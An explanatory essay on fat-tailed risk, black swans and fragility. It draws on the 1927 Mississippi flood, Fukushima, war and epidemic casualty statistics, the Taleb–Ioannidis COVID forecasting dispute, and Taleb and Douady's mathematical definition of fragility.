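# Black swans, fat tails and fragility: what goes wrong when systems are optimised under a model that leaves out rare disasters

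## What efficiency measures assume, and what a fat tail is

An efficiency metric is a number that people tune a system to improve, such as average cost, the share of capacity in use, or investment return per unit of risk. Calculating it requires a statistical model of what can happen. If the model understates how often rare, very large losses occur or how large they are, tuning a system to the metric tends to make it do well in ordinary times and fail badly in extreme ones. Hydrologists, insurers and statisticians have worked on parts of this problem for about a century. The writer now most associated with it is Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader whose books made "black swan" an everyday phrase for a disaster that nobody had allowed for.

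### The highest flood on record

Levees are earth banks that keep a river off the land beside it. Engineers on the lower Mississippi long based levee heights on past floods. *Designing the Project Flood* (2011), a history of the river's design standards, describes a policy of building levees high enough to withstand "the last great flood of record". After a federal act of 1917, the standard was three feet above the high water of 1912. The improved levees held through several high waters, and by the end of 1926, according to the Army Corps of Engineers' *Mississippi River Flood Control*, both the public and the Mississippi River Commission, the federal body in charge, thought the problem was nearly solved. The flood of 1927 then broke the main river levees in thirteen places, covered nearly 26,000 square miles and drove more than 700,000 people from their homes. The Corps counts more than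 500 dead, while GEER's *2011 Lower Mississippi River Flood Report*, by a group of geotechnical engineers, gives 246.

Choosing the height of such a levee involves a hazard, a model, a measure and a design. The hazard is the range of levels the river could reach next year, with their true probabilities. The model is what the planner believes about those levels. A planner who uses the record as the model gives every level up to the old high-water mark some chance and every higher level none. The planner then uses the model to compute a measure, such as the yearly cost of the levee plus the average yearly flood damage, and picks the design with the best score. Under the record model, a levee at the old mark already reduces the average damage to zero. Building higher would add cost without benefit, so the planner stops there, perhaps adding a few feet for safety.

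Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the flood record itself contradicts this model. The highest flood on record exceeded an earlier record, so a planner who had built to the earlier one would have been unprepared. On the Mississippi, the design also altered the hazard, because levees confine water that once spread over the floodplain. In 1922, a year after a natural outlet at Cypress Creek closed, the river set record heights on part of its lower course with less flow than in 1912 or 1916, and people downstream blamed the closure.

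After 1927 the engineers based their designs on a calculated flood instead of the record of past floods. Federal meteorologists combined the largest flood they thought the Ohio could produce with simultaneous crests on the upper Mississippi, the Cumberland and the Tennessee, which gave a flow of 2.4 million cubic feet per second at Cairo, Illinois. The plan set the design level there at 59 feet, assuming a floodway would divert part of the water. Nine years later the river reached 59.51 feet at Cairo with a flow of only 2.1 million. The present design flood, in force since 1956, combines three real storms that did not occur together: the storm of 1937 with a tenth more runoff, the storm of 1950 three days later, and three days after that the storm of 1938, moved 90 miles north and turned by 20 degrees. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *MRT Levees* illustrates the effect of the change with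 a typical levee near Greenville, Mississippi, which was 22 feet high in 1927 and is now 30.

A better model of the river does not fix a bad measure, however. Suppose a planner knew the exact probability of every flood but scored designs only by the number of years in which water came over the top. A shallow spill into a field would then count the same as the flood of 1927.

### The numbers that planners compute

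Suppose a town's flood losses are drawn from 100 equally likely years. Floods cost nothing in 80 of those years, $2 million in each of another 15, and $4, $6, $10, $15 and $35 million in the remaining five. This list of outcomes and their chances is a *distribution*. Its *mean*, the average weighted by chance, is $1 million a year. Its *standard deviation*, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is about $4 million. Because the distances are squared, the worst year alone accounts for roughly three-quarters of their total. The *tail* is the far end of the distribution, here the five worst years.

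*Value at risk* is the loss that the town should exceed only with a stated small probability. At 5 per cent it is $2 million, because losses exceed that figure in five of the hundred years. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in those five years, $14 million. If the worst year were ten times as bad, at $350 million, expected shortfall would rise to $77 million and the mean to a little over $4 million, but value at risk would stay at $2 million. A manager with a value-at-risk limit can therefore take on potential losses of any size beyond the cut-off without changing the measured value at risk.

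When investors speak of "return per unit of risk", they usually mean the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return divided by its standard deviation. A strategy that earns 6 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12 per cent, has a ratio of 0.5. Both the average and the standard deviation may be hard to estimate, or may not exist.

A model is *misspecified* when its form is wrong for the thing it describes, so more data will not fix it. If someone fits a normal distribution (the bell curve) to the town's losses, another thousand years of data will only give more precise estimates of the mean and standard deviation. The $35 million year lies more than eight standard deviations above the mean, which makes it all but impossible under a normal distribution, although it comes once in a hundred years. Similarly, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed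 in 1998, at least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. The odds of such an event are about 1 in 10²³ under a normal distribution, but Taleb calculates that they are 1 in 203 under a fat-tailed distribution of the same scale. Anyone who had given the fat-tailed distribution even a small chance of being right should conclude from the loss that the normal distribution was wrong.

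Flood ratings depend on the same choice of curve. Engineers commonly rate a levee by the size of flood it can contain, such as the flood with a 1 per cent chance in any year, as the American Society of Civil Engineers explains in a booklet for residents, *So, You Live Behind a Levee!*. Even if the rating is right, a house behind that levee has about a 26 per cent chance of facing a larger flood during a thirty-year mortgage. The rating may well be wrong. A historian interviewed in PBS's *As Mississippi rises, flood historian discusses great flood of 1927* put the main Mississippi levees at roughly a once-in-750-years flood, but added that nobody can really size such a flood from a couple of hundred years of data. The estimate therefore depends on the curve engineers choose. Merz (2022) reports that flood peaks often have heavier tails than the distributions in common use, and Macdonald, Merz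 and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-tailed flood peak distributions*, warn that wrongly assuming light tails can lead engineers to underestimate extreme floods.

### Thin tails and fat tails

Taleb explains the difference with two pairs of strangers. If two people picked at random have heights that add up to 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most likely combination is 2.05 metres each, rather than 10 centimetres and 4 metres. If two people picked at random have $36 million between them, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000, rather than $18 million each.

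Under a normal distribution, the chance that a draw is more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, so the chance that two independent draws both are is about 1.8 in a million. The chance that a single draw is more than six above is about one in a billion. Two deviations of more than three are therefore about 1,800 times as likely as one of more than six. For wealth, Taleb gives an illustrative table in which 1 person in 4,000 has more than $8 million and 1 in 16,000 has more than $16 million. The chance that two people chosen at random both have more than $8 million is 1 in 16 million, so one person having more than $16 million is a thousand times as likely.

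Taleb calls the world of thin tails *Mediocristan*, where no single observation can much change the total of a large sample. He calls the world of fat tails *Extremistan*, where a few extreme observations dominate the total. Heights belong to Mediocristan. Nair, Wierman and Zwart note in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that the average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall and that most people's heights are within 10 inches of that, whereas fortunes differ by orders of magnitude.

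Fat tails make moderate deviations rarer and the occasional very large one larger. A normal variable stays within one standard deviation of its mean 68 per cent of the time. Taleb finds that this figure rises to between 75 and 95 per cent as the tails fatten to resemble those of financial markets. A fat-tailed system can therefore look calmer than a thin-tailed one for years.

### From thin to power law

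The tails of distributions range from thin to fat. The thinnest-tailed distributions have a hard upper limit, like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. The normal distribution has no limit, but its tail falls so fast that very large values hardly matter. The next group has somewhat fatter tails than the normal, but sums of draws from these distributions still quickly approach a bell curve.

Taleb places the real border between thin and fat tails at the *subexponential* class. A distribution is subexponential if, as x grows, the chance that the sum of two independent draws exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single draw does. The ratio approaches 2 because a very large sum almost always comes from one very large draw, and either draw can be the large one. The lognormal, a variable whose logarithm is normal, belongs to this class. It behaves like a thin-tailed variable when its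 variance is low and like a very fat-tailed one when its variance is high.

*Power laws* have the fattest tails in the subexponential class. For large x, the chance of exceeding x falls like x to the power minus alpha. A lower alpha, or *tail exponent*, means a fatter tail. In Taleb's wealth table, each doubling of the fortune divides the number of people by four (2²), so alpha is 2. The pattern has no natural limit, and 1 person in 64,000 would have more than $32 million. There is also no typical large fortune, because with an alpha of 2 the people above any high cut-off own on average twice the cut-off. Under a normal distribution, the average of values more than four standard deviations above the mean is only slightly more than four standard deviations above it.

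Alpha also determines which averages are finite. If alpha is 2, doubling x multiplies its square by four and divides the chance of exceeding it by four. Each further doubling therefore adds as much to the average square as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. In general, the average of x to the power p is finite only when alpha is greater than p.

| Alpha | Which averages exist | What becomes of the measures |
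|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No finite mean | Average cost and expected shortfall are infinite |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Mean, but no finite variance | Average cost exists; standard deviation and Sharpe ratio do not |
| Above 2, up to 4 | Mean and variance (the average cube only above 3), but no average fourth power | Standard deviation exists, but the variance estimated from a sample has no finite variance of its own |
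| Above 4 | The first four powers at least | Standard methods apply in principle, given enough data |

Value at risk is a cut-off rather than an average, so it exists for every alpha. A spreadsheet will return a standard deviation for any set of numbers, including numbers from a distribution that has no finite standard deviation. Even when the averages exist, estimates of them can take a very long time to settle.

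Nair and colleagues remark that five people from different fields are likely to give five definitions of "heavy-tailed". Their own definition covers every distribution whose tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve, which is a wider class than the power laws Taleb mostly has in mind when he writes about fat tails. They also warn that researchers have repeatedly claimed to find heavy tails in new fields by using intuitive but flawed statistics. Later work has refuted some of these claims, including those about the structure of the internet and the power grid. Some hazards don't have fat tails, so each one needs to be checked against data.

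### Black swans and grey swans

Europeans used "black swan" to mean something impossible until Dutch sailors saw the birds in Australia in 1697. Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) applied the term to events with three features: they lie outside regular expectations, their impact is extreme, and people explain them afterwards as if they had been foreseeable. The 2020 book defines a black swan more plainly as any highly consequential event that lies "outside what you can expect and model".

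Whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer knows. A turkey's slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, and the attacks of September 11 were one for the victims but not for the attackers. Taleb concludes that an "objective" probability model of black swans is impossible and would defeat the purpose of the idea. A *grey swan* is also rare and consequential, but it fits the statistical properties the observer has assumed. Taleb's example is the fall of the pound after the Brexit referendum, which looks like an extreme outlier under a normal distribution but lies close to the line when plotted as a power law. The same event can be a black swan under one model and a grey swan under another. The 1927 Mississippi flood was a black swan for a landowner who had trusted the levees the year before, but it would have been a grey swan for a hydrologist with a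 fat-tailed model of flood peaks.

A black swan is an event that the observer's model left out. Readers often equate it with a draw from a fat tail, but Taleb writes that "it is not about fat tails", although "fat tails make them worse". A planner can leave out a possibility in any field. In a thin-tailed field the omission tends to do little harm, because single events do not move the total far, but in a fat-tailed field it may be ruinous. Because the label depends on the observer, calling a disaster a black swan only repeats the complaint that someone's model left it out, and does not excuse that person.

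### A short history

Vilfredo Pareto found more than a century ago that a fifth of Italy's people controlled four-fifths of its property, and the simplest power law is named after him. The actuary Filip Lundberg, at the start of the twentieth century, and the mathematician Harald Cramér, in the 1930s, worked out when an insurer can survive. Their condition was that ruin must be more likely to come from many losses than from one. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, developed in the same decades. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed in 1928 that these maxima, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distribution. In the 1940s Emil Gumbel applied the theory to river floods, using a family with a light tail.

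Benoit Mandelbrot brought fat tails into finance in 1963 with a study of cotton prices. The price changes fitted a power law with an alpha of about 1.7, which implies infinite variance and so invalidates much of the portfolio theory then becoming popular. Taleb, who considers Mandelbrot a teacher, presented the argument to general readers in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) and *The Black Swan*. *Antifragile* (2012) then shifted the focus from the rare event to whatever is exposed to it. An engineer who cannot estimate the chance of a shock may still be able to measure how fast the damage grows with the shock's size.

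## What fat tails do to averages and forecasts

The chance of a rare shock is hard to estimate, partly because fat-tailed and thin-tailed variables can look much alike over the range people usually see. Outside that range they differ enormously, even when they have the same mean and standard deviation.

### Two variables with the same standard deviation

The Student t distribution is a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, and its tail exponent, alpha, equals its degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom, alpha is 3, a value common in financial data, as Taleb notes in *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018). Dividing such a variable by the square root of 3 gives it a standard deviation of 1, like the standard normal. The scaled variable's chance of exceeding x is 1/2 − (1/π) × [x/(1 + x²) + arctan x].

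| Standard deviations above the mean | Chance that a normal draw is higher | Chance that a Student t draw is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.31% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10²³ | about 1 in 4,800 |

The fat-tailed variable is slightly less likely than the normal one to exceed two standard deviations, but about a hundred times as likely to exceed four. If each draw is a day's trading loss and there are 250 trading days a year, a loss of ten standard deviations or more happens about once every 19 years under the Student t distribution and practically never under the normal distribution.

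Suppose a firm assumes that its daily losses are normally distributed and holds enough capital to cover them on all but one day in 10,000, which is 3.7 standard deviations. If the losses actually follow the Student t curve, they will exceed this capital about once in 260 days. To cover all but one day in 10,000, the firm would need 12.8 standard deviations.

The firm may see no warning in its own records. A sample of 100 Student t draws has a 54 per cent chance of containing none more than four standard deviations from the mean. The draws do cluster more closely around the mean than normal draws would, with 82 per cent within one standard deviation, but a manager would probably take the extra quiet days as a sign of safety.

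### Why a sample average misleads

In a Pareto distribution, every value exceeds some minimum L, and the chance of exceeding x is (L/x)^α. If α is above 1, the mean is αL/(α − 1), and the share of observations below the mean is 1 − ((α − 1)/α)^α.

In the "80/20" case, the split that Pareto found in Italian property, alpha is about 1.16. The mean is then 7.25 times the minimum, while half of all observations are less than about 1.8 times the minimum. About 90 per cent of observations fall below the mean. Taleb puts the share at 92 per cent, but direct calculation gives 91 per cent even with an alpha of 1.13, which he often uses for the 80/20 case.

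A small sample will probably miss the few very large values that raise the mean, so its average will probably be too low. Occasionally a sample includes one of them, and its average is far too high. These errors cancel out over many samples, but someone with a single flood record or trading history has only one.

When a variable has a fat tail, more data improves the estimate of its average only slowly. The largest of n Pareto draws is typically around n^(1/α) times the minimum possible value, because one draw in n exceeds that level on average. When α is between 1 and 2, the largest draws cause most of the error in the total, so that error grows like n^(1/α). The average is the total divided by n, so its error shrinks like n^(1/α − 1). Halving the error takes four times as much data for a thin-tailed variable, eight times as much when α is 1.5, and 512 times as much when α is 1.125.

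Taleb has calculated how many observations of a fat-tailed variable are needed for their average to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. For symmetric distributions, he gets 567 at an alpha of 1.5 and about 575,000 at 1.25. For the 80/20 case, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives 10¹⁴, while Taleb's other writings give different estimates, one of more than 10⁹ and another of at least 10¹¹.

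These figures depend heavily on which measure of spread the comparison holds equal. Taleb's table gives the variables the same scale parameter, so the symmetric variable with an alpha of 1.125 is, on average, almost five times as far from its mean as the normal one. Giving the two the same average distance from the mean instead reduces the number of observations needed to about 4 million, which is still far more than any record of floods or wars contains.

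The case against averages is weaker for an alpha above 2. If the Student t variable and the normal variable have the same standard deviation, their sample averages have the same standard deviation at every sample size. Taleb compares their average distance from the mean instead. An exact calculation from his formula for that distance shows that the Student t variable needs about 44 observations to match 30 normal ones. His own figure of 120 comes from a rough approximation.

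At an alpha of 3, estimates of the standard deviation are unreliable because their error depends on the average fourth power, which is infinite. Taleb added up the fourth powers of price changes in several markets and found that a single observation accounted for 79 per cent of the total for the S&P 500 over 56 years, and 94 per cent for silver over 46 years. With normal data, the largest observation would account for less than about 1 per cent. One day's trading can therefore greatly change a Sharpe ratio computed from such a history.

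### No typical large loss

An engineer who knows that a flood will overtop a wall would also like to know by how much. For a Pareto variable, the average of all values above a threshold K is K × α/(α − 1). This is why the fortunes with an alpha of 2 averaged twice the cut-off. The average is one and a half times the threshold if alpha is 3, three times if alpha is 1.5, and more than seven times in the 80/20 case.

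When the Student t variable from the table exceeds four standard deviations, its average value is 6.1, compared with 4.2 for the normal variable. When it exceeds ten, its average is 15. Someone who assumes that a flood that tops a wall will only just top it therefore makes a small error if water levels follow the normal distribution, and a large one if they follow the Student t.

The same mistake appears in calculations of expected loss. Taleb criticises writers on decision-making for multiplying the chance of passing a threshold by the loss at the threshold. For a Pareto loss with an alpha of 1.5, the result is only a third of the expected loss beyond the threshold.

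Fat tails also matter when judging forecasters. Taleb's *Fooled by Randomness* describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall because he expects any fall to be much larger. Conversely, a strategy that earns $1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses $200 on the remaining day has an average loss of about $1 a day, but a score that counts only correct predictions would rate it highly.

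### When planners take a record for a limit

The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that a man thinks the biggest river he has seen is the biggest there is. Taleb uses his name for the belief that the largest event seen so far is the largest possible. If yearly floods are independent and the hazard does not change, there is an even chance that the next hundred years will bring a larger flood than any in the last hundred. That chance is the same for thin and fat tails, but the tail affects how far the new record exceeds the old one. Under a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α > 1, the first value to pass the old record will on average be α/(α − 1) times as large as that record.

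In the 1960s, the designers of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant planned for tsunamis of up to 3.1 metres, the level the sea had reached at the nearby port of Onahama after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, recalculated the figure in 2002 and raised it to 5.7 metres. The wave that flooded the plant on 11 March 2011 was about 14 to 15 metres high, more than four times the original figure.

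Chronicles and sand deposits already recorded a great tsunami in 869 on the coast north of Fukushima, so a longer record would have helped the plant's designers. But their method would still have been unsafe, because it left no room for a tsunami larger than any on record. Fukushima does not prove that tsunami heights follow a power law.

### Estimating the part of the mean that nobody has seen

The mean of a distribution includes events larger than any in the sample. Taleb calls their contribution the hidden part of the mean. For a Pareto variable with a minimum of 1, the share of the mean that comes from values above K is K^(1 − α). The largest of 100 draws will fall roughly at the level that one draw in 100 exceeds. In the 80/20 case, 53 per cent of the mean comes from values above that level. With 10,000 draws, the share is 28 per cent. With an α of 3 and 100 draws, it is about 5 per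 cent.

The *shadow mean* is an attempt to include this part. The statistician fits a tail to the data and calculates the mean that the fitted tail implies, instead of averaging the data directly. For the Pareto, the statistician estimates alpha and puts it into α/(α − 1). This method makes better use of the data when the power law is right, but small errors in alpha can change the result greatly. With 100 observations and a true alpha of 1.16, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.12. An estimate one standard error too high lowers the calculated mean from 7.25 times the minimum to 4.6 times, and an estimate one standard error too low raises it to 24 times.

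In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) applied the idea to 565 wars and other conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They rescaled the casualties to the world population of 2015. The fitted alpha was about 0.63, which would make the mean infinite, but this is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

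They dealt with this by stretching the scale of casualties so that the world population, 7.2 billion, moved to infinity while ordinary values hardly changed. They fitted a power-law tail to the stretched numbers and then converted back to the original scale, which gives a large but finite mean, called the shadow mean. For conflicts above 145,000 casualties, the sample mean was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, or 2.08 times as high. With other thresholds, from 50,000 to a million, the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion people increased the shadow mean to 40.4 million.

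In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb used the same method on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The sample mean was 4.9 million deaths and the median 76,000. Above a threshold of 200,000 deaths, the sample mean was 13.9 million and the shadow mean 20.1 million. Combining this shadow mean with the data for the smaller epidemics raised the overall mean from 4.9 to 7 million.

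The evidence for an infinite mean is weaker than the paper's language suggests. Only about 25 epidemics lie above the threshold. Cirillo and Taleb estimate the inverse of alpha at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. That is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the boundary between finite and infinite means. They also altered each death toll at random by up to 20 per cent in 10,000 copies of the data and found that the estimate changed little. This tests whether errors in the historical figures affect the estimate, but it does not make up for the shortage of large epidemics.

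Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objected that a lognormal distribution could explain the same data. He fitted one to the 72 epidemics, drew an artificial sample from it and argued that the sample behaves much like the real data. One of his tests was the average excess over a threshold, which Cirillo and Taleb had used as a sign of a power law. A lognormal variable has a finite mean even though it has no upper limit, but its tail can still be very fat in practice. Corral's result therefore undermines the claim about infinite means more than the advice to take extreme epidemics seriously.

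### Did statisticians already know this?

In 2007 *The American Statistician* published several reviews of *The Black Swan* along with an article by Taleb. Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe praised the book but thought much of its criticism of statisticians was unfounded. Robert Lund wrote that professional statisticians would find it naive and full of overstatement. Aaron Brown complained that Taleb seemed unaware of robust methods, which limit the influence of extreme observations, and nonparametric methods, which do not assume that data follow a particular curve. Brown still recommended the book to statisticians.

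The reviewers had a good case on the mathematics. Extreme value theory was almost eighty years old, and Dutch engineers had used it to set the height of their sea defences. Taleb himself relies on it. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, an essay published a year after the reviews, he says that society is put at risk by people who use statistics without understanding them or for their own ends, not by true statisticians. The statistician William Briggs, whose view is close to Taleb's, quotes him in *The limits of statistics* as calling professional statisticians "remarkably introspective and self-critical".

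Taleb's complaint about practice is harder to dismiss. He says that professors and practitioners often tell him there is "nothing new about fat tails" just after analysing something with variance, the Sharpe ratio or value at risk. He also searched a 9,400-page encyclopedia of statistics for advice on how large a sample must be for the standard approximations to work, and found none.

Taleb replies to Brown that a robust measure may stay steady after an extreme event because it discards the relevant information. In the town whose flood losses average $1 million a year, leaving out the worst year in a hundred as an outlier would cut the average by a third. Using the past data as they stand, without assuming any curve, avoids that error but repeats the mistake of the early levee planners. Taleb calculates that this approach understates extreme losses on US stock indices by a factor of 5 to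 70. Robust methods are still useful for describing a typical year, but they are unsuitable for setting the height of a levee or the size of a reserve.

### The dispute over pandemic forecasts

In March 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions about COVID-19 without reliable data. Taleb attacked this position, and the International Institute of Forecasters invited both men to set out their views. According to the Institute's *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), both thought that forecasting had failed. Ioannidis thought forecasts were necessary but unreliable, while Taleb rejected basing decisions on a single predicted number.

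Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) listed some failed forecasts in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the US state of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other things. They wrote that no serious modeller would summarise a skewed distribution with one number. They recommended using full predictive distributions, which give a probability for every outcome, and continually checking the models against results.

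Taleb and colleagues answered that the problem was more fundamental than bad modelling. Suppose an epidemic grows by a factor of e^R over some period, where R is its cumulative growth rate. If R follows an exponential distribution, the chance that it exceeds r is e^(−λr). The epidemic grows by a factor of more than x when R exceeds the logarithm of x, which has probability x^(−λ). Moderate, thin-tailed uncertainty about growth becomes a power law for deaths, with λ as its alpha. If R is normal instead, deaths follow the lognormal curve that Corral proposed. Neither curve can hold without limit, because real epidemics eventually run out of people to infect. But long before that, small errors in the growth rate can produce very large errors in a forecast.

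The two sides also disagreed about how to score a forecast. If a warning leads people to act, the deaths it predicted may not occur. Taleb and colleagues concluded that nobody can judge such a warning by its accuracy. Ioannidis and colleagues feared that modellers would use this argument to excuse any error by crediting lockdowns with the whole difference between prediction and outcome. Both concerns are reasonable, and settling a particular case requires estimating what would have happened without the measures.

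Ioannidis and colleagues separately argued that the study of 72 epidemics suffered from selection bias. They said that thousands of outbreaks may have killed more than 1,000 people and that historians recorded mainly the famous ones. The first epidemic in the dataset to originate in sub-Saharan Africa is HIV/AIDS, dated to 1920. Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value theory is designed to focus on the largest events. They also estimated alpha from random samples of 30 of the 72 epidemics and got similar results each time.

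Both sides are partly right. Adding missing outbreaks that killed a few thousand people would not change the fitted alpha or the 20.1 million shadow mean for large epidemics, because those outbreaks are far below the threshold of 200,000 deaths. But it would lower the overall mean. If a thousand small outbreaks are missing, that mean falls from 7 million to about half a million deaths per outbreak. Selecting 30 of the recorded epidemics at random cannot reveal the effect of missing outbreaks, because every selection comes from the same incomplete list.

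The sharpest disagreement was over what to do. Taleb and colleagues compared waiting for better evidence to waiting for an accident before putting on a seat belt. They favoured early measures such as quarantining travellers, limiting superspreader events and wearing masks, and described lockdowns as the consequence of failing to take them. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted an immediate lockdown while 50 million deaths seemed possible, but compared a long one to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They wanted planners to consider the worst outcomes of the measures too, such as an estimated 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025. This is a fair demand, because a fat tail is a reason not to plan for the average epidemic but does not show that a particular measure does more good than harm.

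The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), wrote that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Later evaluations support him. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases by 24 teams. Ranges that should have contained the true number 95 per cent of the time did so less than half the time while cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The full predictive distributions that Ioannidis and colleagues had recommended were thus least reliable during surges, when hospitals had the greatest need for them. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

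In June 2020, when the recorded COVID-19 death toll was about 450,000, Ioannidis and colleagues suggested that the new virus might resemble an older coronavirus that had probably killed over a million people around 1890, but they also warned that millions might die in later waves. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is roughly three times the average death toll of the 72 historical epidemics, even with lockdowns and, from the end of 2020, vaccines.

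## Fragility as harm that grows faster than the shock

In *Antifragile*, Taleb studies the damage a shock would do instead of its probability. People can often learn about this damage by examining a bridge or a budget, without a long history of disasters. Harm that grows more than in proportion to the shock is *accelerating harm*. A system with accelerating harm loses more from a shock that is worse than usual than it gains from one that is milder than usual by the same amount.

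### The coffee cup

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, infer from a coffee cup's survival of thousands of small knocks in daily use that harm to the cup grows faster than the force of the knock. If harm were proportional to force, and one blow of 100 units would break the cup, then 100 knocks of one unit would break it too, and it would have broken long ago. A one-unit knock must therefore do far less than a hundredth of the damage that breaks the cup.

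Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter of *Antifragile*, illustrates the point with a rabbinical story. A king who has sworn to crush his son with a large stone keeps his oath by having the stone cut into pebbles and pelting his son with them. A car also suffers more damage from hitting a wall once at 50 miles an hour than from hitting it ten times at 5. If injury were proportional to the height of a fall, about 9,000 one-millimetre drops would do as much harm as a fatal fall of 30 feet. Taleb reckons that a person would then die within hours just from walking around and touching things.

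The argument works for things that have already been through many small shocks whose damage adds up. It does not cover a tyre, which loses tread roughly in proportion to the distance it travels and still lasts for years. Nor does it cover a body that heals between injuries, which could survive many small ones even if harm were proportional to the size of the shock, or a new bridge, which has not yet been through many small shocks. Even for the cup, the argument shows only that harm accelerates somewhere between an everyday knock and the blow that breaks it, but not where. The acceleration also stops at the force that shatters the cup, because a harder blow does no further harm.

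### Why average conditions mislead

When harm accelerates as conditions worsen, a plan based on average conditions is too optimistic. Taleb and Douady give the example of a government that expects unemployment to average 9 per cent over three years and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion in its own currency. At 8 per cent the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 per cent it would be 550 billion. If 8 and 10 per cent are equally likely, the average deficit is 312.5 billion. The forecast is 112.5 billion too low, even though 9 per cent is the correct average.

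This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*, which Johan Jensen published in 1906. When a response curves upwards, the average response is at least as large as the response to the average input. Here, unemployment one point lower reduces the deficit by 125 billion, while unemployment one point higher increases it by 350 billion, so errors in the two directions do not cancel, as they would if the deficit rose by the same amount with every point. Such a response is a *convex* loss or, when graphed as gains, a *concave* payoff.

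The size of the error depends on the spread. If unemployment has a 50 per cent chance of being 9 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance each of being 8 or 10 per cent, the forecast is only 56.25 billion too low. If the response curves upwards throughout a range, widening the spread within that range around the same average never lowers the average response and usually raises it (Taleb, 2018, *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*). So when harm accelerates, someone who plans for average conditions can know that any error in the forecast will be an underestimate, even without knowing its size.

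### Taleb and Douady's definition

Jensen's inequality concerns the average, which does not show whether the extra loss comes from many slightly bad days or a single ruinous one. Taleb and Douady therefore measure what happens beyond a chosen threshold. To illustrate their calculation, suppose a trading firm's daily result, x, is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million.

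1. Choose a centre, Ω, and a threshold below it, K. Here the centre is zero and the threshold is a loss of $3 million, which would close the firm.
2. Calculate the *lower semi-deviation*, s, which is the average shortfall below the centre when days above it count as zero. In symbols, s = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx over all x below Ω, where f is the probability density. For the firm, s is about $399,000.
3. Calculate the *tail loss*, ξ(K, s), which is the same integral taken only over x below K. It equals the chance of passing the threshold multiplied by the average loss on the days when that happens. For the firm, it is about $4,400 a day.
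4. Find how fast the tail loss grows as s grows. This rate, the derivative ∂ξ/∂s, is the *fragility* at K.

If the firm's standard deviation rises from $0.9 million to $1.1 million, s rises by about a fifth, from $359,000 to $439,000. The tail loss rises more than sevenfold, from about $1,400 to $10,600. The ratio of the increase in tail loss to the increase in s is 0.12, or 0.11 for very small changes. Days beyond the threshold account for 1 per cent of s but 11 per cent of any small increase in it.

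An error in the spread changes the tail loss by a larger percentage the further out the threshold lies. For a normal variable, a 1 per cent increase in spread raises the tail loss beyond k standard deviations by about (1 + k²) per cent, which is about 5 per cent at two standard deviations and 17 per cent at four.

Taleb and Douady chose these quantities with fat tails in mind. The lower semi-deviation is finite whenever the losses have a finite mean, so it still works for an alpha between 1 and 2, where the standard deviation does not exist. They multiply the average loss beyond K by the probability of such a loss to capture both how bad these losses are and how often they occur. Fragility also depends on the threshold, so one investment may be more fragile than another at a small loss but less fragile at a ruinous one.

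Losses often come from an outside shock, such as a flood or a change in a market price. For these cases, Taleb and Douady measure how fast the tail loss grows as the spread of the shock increases, and call this rate *inherited* fragility.

### From the shape of the response to the tail

Their *fragility transfer theorem* connects fragility to the shape of the response. Let X be the shock and Y the result, with lower values worse for both. Broadly, Y is more fragile than X if Y falls faster and faster as X gets worse. More precisely, Y is more fragile than X exactly when the weighted sum of the response's curvature at each point below the centre is negative. The weights depend on the threshold and on the distribution of X.

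The theorem requires a smooth response in which a worse shock always gives a worse result. Widening the spread of X must also make X more likely to fall below any given level under the centre. Inferring greater fragility from a response that bends downwards in the tail requires two further conditions. The threshold must be far enough out, at least 1.585 standard deviations below the mean for a normal variable. The response must also be close to a straight line near the centre, because the weight changes sign there.

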